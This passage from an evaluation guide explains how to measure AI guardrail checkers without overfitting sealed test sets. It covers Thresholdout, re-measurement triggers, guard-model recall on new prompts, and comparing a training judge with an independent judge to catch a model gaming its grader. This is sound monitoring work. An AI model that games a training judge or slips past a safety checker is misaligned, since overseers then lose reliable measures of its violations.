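Even the scores from a sealed set reveal something about its contents. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation in which the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on fresh data. An analyst chose the 500 features that best predicted the labels in a training set of 10,000 examples, using a held-out set of another 10,000 to confirm each one. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data.

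Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program compares the result on the training set with the result on the held-out set.
3. If the two are close, it returns only the training result. A little random noise blurs the cut-off.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
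5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the simulation, this method prevented the false 63% result. For a guardrail, the working set would serve as the training set. But the method needs large samples. In a sealed set of 60 cases, one case moves the score by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

A smaller team can limit the number of attempts and report only "pass" or "fail" for each. Dwork and colleagues prove that k yes-or-no answers multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^k. If that chance is one in a million for a checker chosen without seeing any answers, it is at most about one in a thousand after ten answers. After 20, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

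### When to measure again

Even if a sealed set stays secret, it can go out of date as users and models change, so the operator also needs people to label fresh random samples of current drafts and released outputs. New planted cases should come from new authors who have not seen the old ones, since any one author eventually runs out of ideas for breaking a rule.

Some changes call for a new measurement straight away:

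| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new language model, or new instructions for it | The violation rate in drafts, the checker's recall and the remaining violation rate |
| A revised policy | The labels on every stored case that the revision affects, then recall and wrongful blocks |
| New rules, prompt or training data for the checker | Recall and wrongful blocks, on sealed cases and a fresh sample |
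| An update to a model used as a judge | Its agreement with human labels |
| A new tool, language or group of users | The remaining violation rate, in a sample that includes them |
| A different limit on retries | The number of violations delivered |

Dietz and colleagues note that providers sometimes update or retire models without notice, so the operator should also repeat the measurements on a schedule.

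Between full measurements, a growing difference in the checker's scores on old and new cases is a sign that the test is becoming less reliable. Suppose a series of repairs raises the checker's score on 60 old cases from 50 to 58. On 60 new cases, the version from before the repairs catches 44 and the current one catches 45. The repairs have mostly fitted the checker to the old cases. Both versions need to be run on the new cases because a low score from the current version alone could just mean that the new authors wrote harder cases.

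The old and new sets also need a similar mix of violations and compliant cases. In Young's comparison of guard models, the accuracy of LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% on public prompts to 24.8% on new ones. The model lets nearly everything through, so it scores well on harmless prompts, which made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its recall may not have fallen. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall did fall, from about 90% to about a third. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so even that drop does not prove that the model had trained on the public ones.

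Another warning sign is that the checker's score improves while an independent score gets worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by grading the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make one judge's score rise while the other's falls.

An operator can make the same comparison using human labels. In the running example, the checker flags 2.48% of drafts and people find violations in 2.00%. If the checker later flags 1.98% while people find violations in 2.50%, the model is writing more violations and the checker is catching fewer. If the checker still wrongly blocks 1% of compliant drafts, its recall has fallen from 75% to 40%.
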